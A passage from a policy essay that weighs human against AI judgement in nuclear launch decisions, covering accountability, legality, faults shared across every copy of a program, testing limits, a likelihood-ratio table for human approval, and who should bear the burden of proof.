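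In nuclear warning, a rule that treats agreement between an officer and a program as confirmation has a serious weakness if the officer works from the program's output, because the officer isn't judging separately. If test data got into the system, as in 1979, an officer who looked only at the main display might agree with the program, and their agreement would count as confirmation. For the rule to work, the officer would have to use different sensor data and record a judgement before seeing the program's answer.

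The rule also treats every mistake as equally bad unless someone adjusts it. Berger and colleagues point out that a machine's threshold can be set so that the group reports a positive result only when both people do. A government could require both people to agree before a launch but put commanders on alert if either one gives a warning.

### Accountability

A government might have reasons to keep a person in charge even if a machine were more accurate. Someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it, and others can question them afterwards. Berger and colleagues consider accountability one reason to keep a person involved even where a machine scores better.

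The Vincennes inquiry shows how limited accountability can be in practice. Defense Secretary Carlucci and Admiral Crowe said the crew's mistakes hadn't come from negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Carlucci wrote that an administrative censure should be withdrawn. The inquiry corrected the public account and led to changes, which is also a form of accountability, but air-crash investigators achieve the same after an autopilot fails.

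After a nuclear war there might be no inquiry. Wanting to avoid blame could also lead a leader to make a worse decision. Participants in the European workshop thought leaders might escalate because they feared history would judge them for hesitating.

If a machine makes the decision, a government could still hold someone responsible, such as the official who approved the machine's use. It may be worse to have an officer who formally decides but lacks the time and information to disagree with the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give someone real control, but not to have them formally approve a decision that a machine has effectively made.

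### Legitimacy and law

Voters give a President the right to decide, under a constitution, even if they choose someone with poor judgement. A program doesn't gain that right by being more accurate, just as a stranger who understands a patient's illness better than the patient does can't consent to an operation for the patient.

This argument is strongest for choosing a response, because that choice depends on what a country values and whom it is willing to harm. It has little force for tracking a missile, which isn't a question for voters. It is also weaker in a dictatorship, where citizens didn't choose the leader, and in any country it doesn't apply to the foreigners who would die, since they didn't choose the leader either.

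Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American "dead hand" is a harder case, because the President would choose each response in advance and a defender could say that the machine would only be carrying out a legitimate order. But the President would have approved a response to a type of attack without deciding whether the evidence at the time justified a launch.

The law provides a more definite reason for human control. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Many lawyers think only people can hold these duties. Kahn and colleagues also mention a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias.

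But a duty to follow the law doesn't show that the law is wise, and governments can change it. Berger and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason to keep people involved, but the act doesn't cover military systems. People may also be able to meet a legal requirement without reviewing the machine's advice carefully. If the law requires only that a person approve each attack, a tired officer who approves everything would comply.

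### The same fault everywhere

If one officer makes a mistake, officers elsewhere may still judge correctly, but a fault in a program can affect every station that uses it, on every shift, until someone notices. Patriot missile batteries had a problem close to this in 2003. The coalition had sent more than 50 batteries to the region, and similar identification problems led to two shootdowns and a near miss within weeks.

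The danger would be greater if rival states used similar AI models to assess each other. Models trained on much of the same text might misinterpret an event in the same way, and both sides would then grow more alarmed at the same time.

However, a person protects against a fault shared by every copy of a program only if they have something the program lacks, such as another source of data. Engineers who find a fault in software can also correct it at every station, whereas retraining every officer takes years and may not work. The risk of shared faults is therefore a good argument against relying on one program, and for including people whose evidence and training differ from the program's.

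### No real crisis to test on

The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in September 2026 that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier nuclear safety reviews, including that governments can adequately test the technology they use. It added that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Each group may miss tests the other would think of.

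To show with 95% confidence that a program recommends a mistaken launch in fewer than 1 in 10,000 false alarms, testers would need to run it through about 30,000 false alarms without a mistake. A computer could simulate that many quickly, but the result would hold only for alarms like the simulated ones. The program might still recommend a mistaken launch in a kind of false alarm that nobody thought to simulate.

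No President has passed such a test either, so the lack of one is a reason to keep more than one kind of judge, not evidence that people judge better. If a person and a program both have unknown weaknesses, requiring both to agree before a launch is safer than relying on either alone, unless they share those weaknesses. Requiring agreement would also make a real attack more likely to go unanswered.

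### A person who only approves

Critics of "human in the loop" policies argue that a person who merely approves what a machine recommends adds little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the related point that AI could speed up decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. The critics' objection is good, and likelihood ratios make it more precise, because a person's approval is itself evidence.

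Suppose a warning system puts the chance of a real attack at 50%, and the leader's threshold for launching is 91%, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much approval from different reviewers would raise that probability if their errors are independent of the system's.

| Reviewer | Approves in a real attack | Approves in a false alarm | Chance of attack after approval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
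| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Good | 90% | 9% | 91% |

A reviewer who decided by coin toss would prevent half of all mistaken launches, but also half of all intended ones, and would give the leader no information about whether an attack was real. A government that only wanted fewer launches could raise the threshold for launching instead. Human approval is useful evidence only if the reviewer approves launches much more often in response to real attacks than to false alarms.

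A human reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine to be useful. A reviewer who is right about 90% of the time can catch some of the mistakes of a system that is right 99% of the time, if the reviewer has separate evidence and both must agree before anyone acts. The earlier finding that people reduce the accuracy of a better AI comes from experiments in which they could change its answer in either direction, whereas a person who can only stop a launch can't cause a mistaken one.

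Armed forces could test whether their reviewers catch machines' mistakes by inserting false warnings into exercises, much as West Point cadets were given false advice, and counting how many the officers approve. Officers who approved nearly all of them would need more time, better information or more freedom to refuse. If none of these helped, the armed forces should stop counting the officers' approval as a safeguard.

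### Who has to prove what

If a government keeps a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons and later learns that a machine would have judged better, it can change the arrangement, but if it puts a machine with worse judgment in charge, it may not find out until the machine has started a nuclear war. Anyone who wants a machine to launch without a person's consent should therefore have to show that it is safe, and no current test could show that.

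A person can also start a nuclear war by mistake, so the principle shouldn't protect people just because they already have the job. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to make an irreversible action easier. That includes a general who wants to launch on one sensor's warning, and anyone who defends a system that lets a President order a launch in minutes with nobody able to refuse.

A machine that makes a launch harder needs less proof of its reliability than one that makes it easier. Suppose people would launch by mistake in 1% of serious false alarms and a program would approve such a launch in 1%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to approve would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch to 0.01%. The program could therefore be useful without being better than the people. But an enemy that could make the program withhold approval could stop a country from retaliating,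 so a second group of people should be able to overrule it. Software that only tracks missiles, and leaves every existing check in place, could go into service after ordinary tests of its accuracy.

Defenders of automated retaliation can object that failing to answer an attack is irreversible too. This objection is weak for a country whose submarines would survive, because it could still retaliate later. A country that might lose all its weapons in the first strike faces two irreversible mistakes, launching on a false alarm and failing to answer a real attack, and it can't decide which to risk by appealing to the burden of proof. Even with little time to decide, it would still need evidence that a machine could estimate the probability of an attack well enough to act alone.
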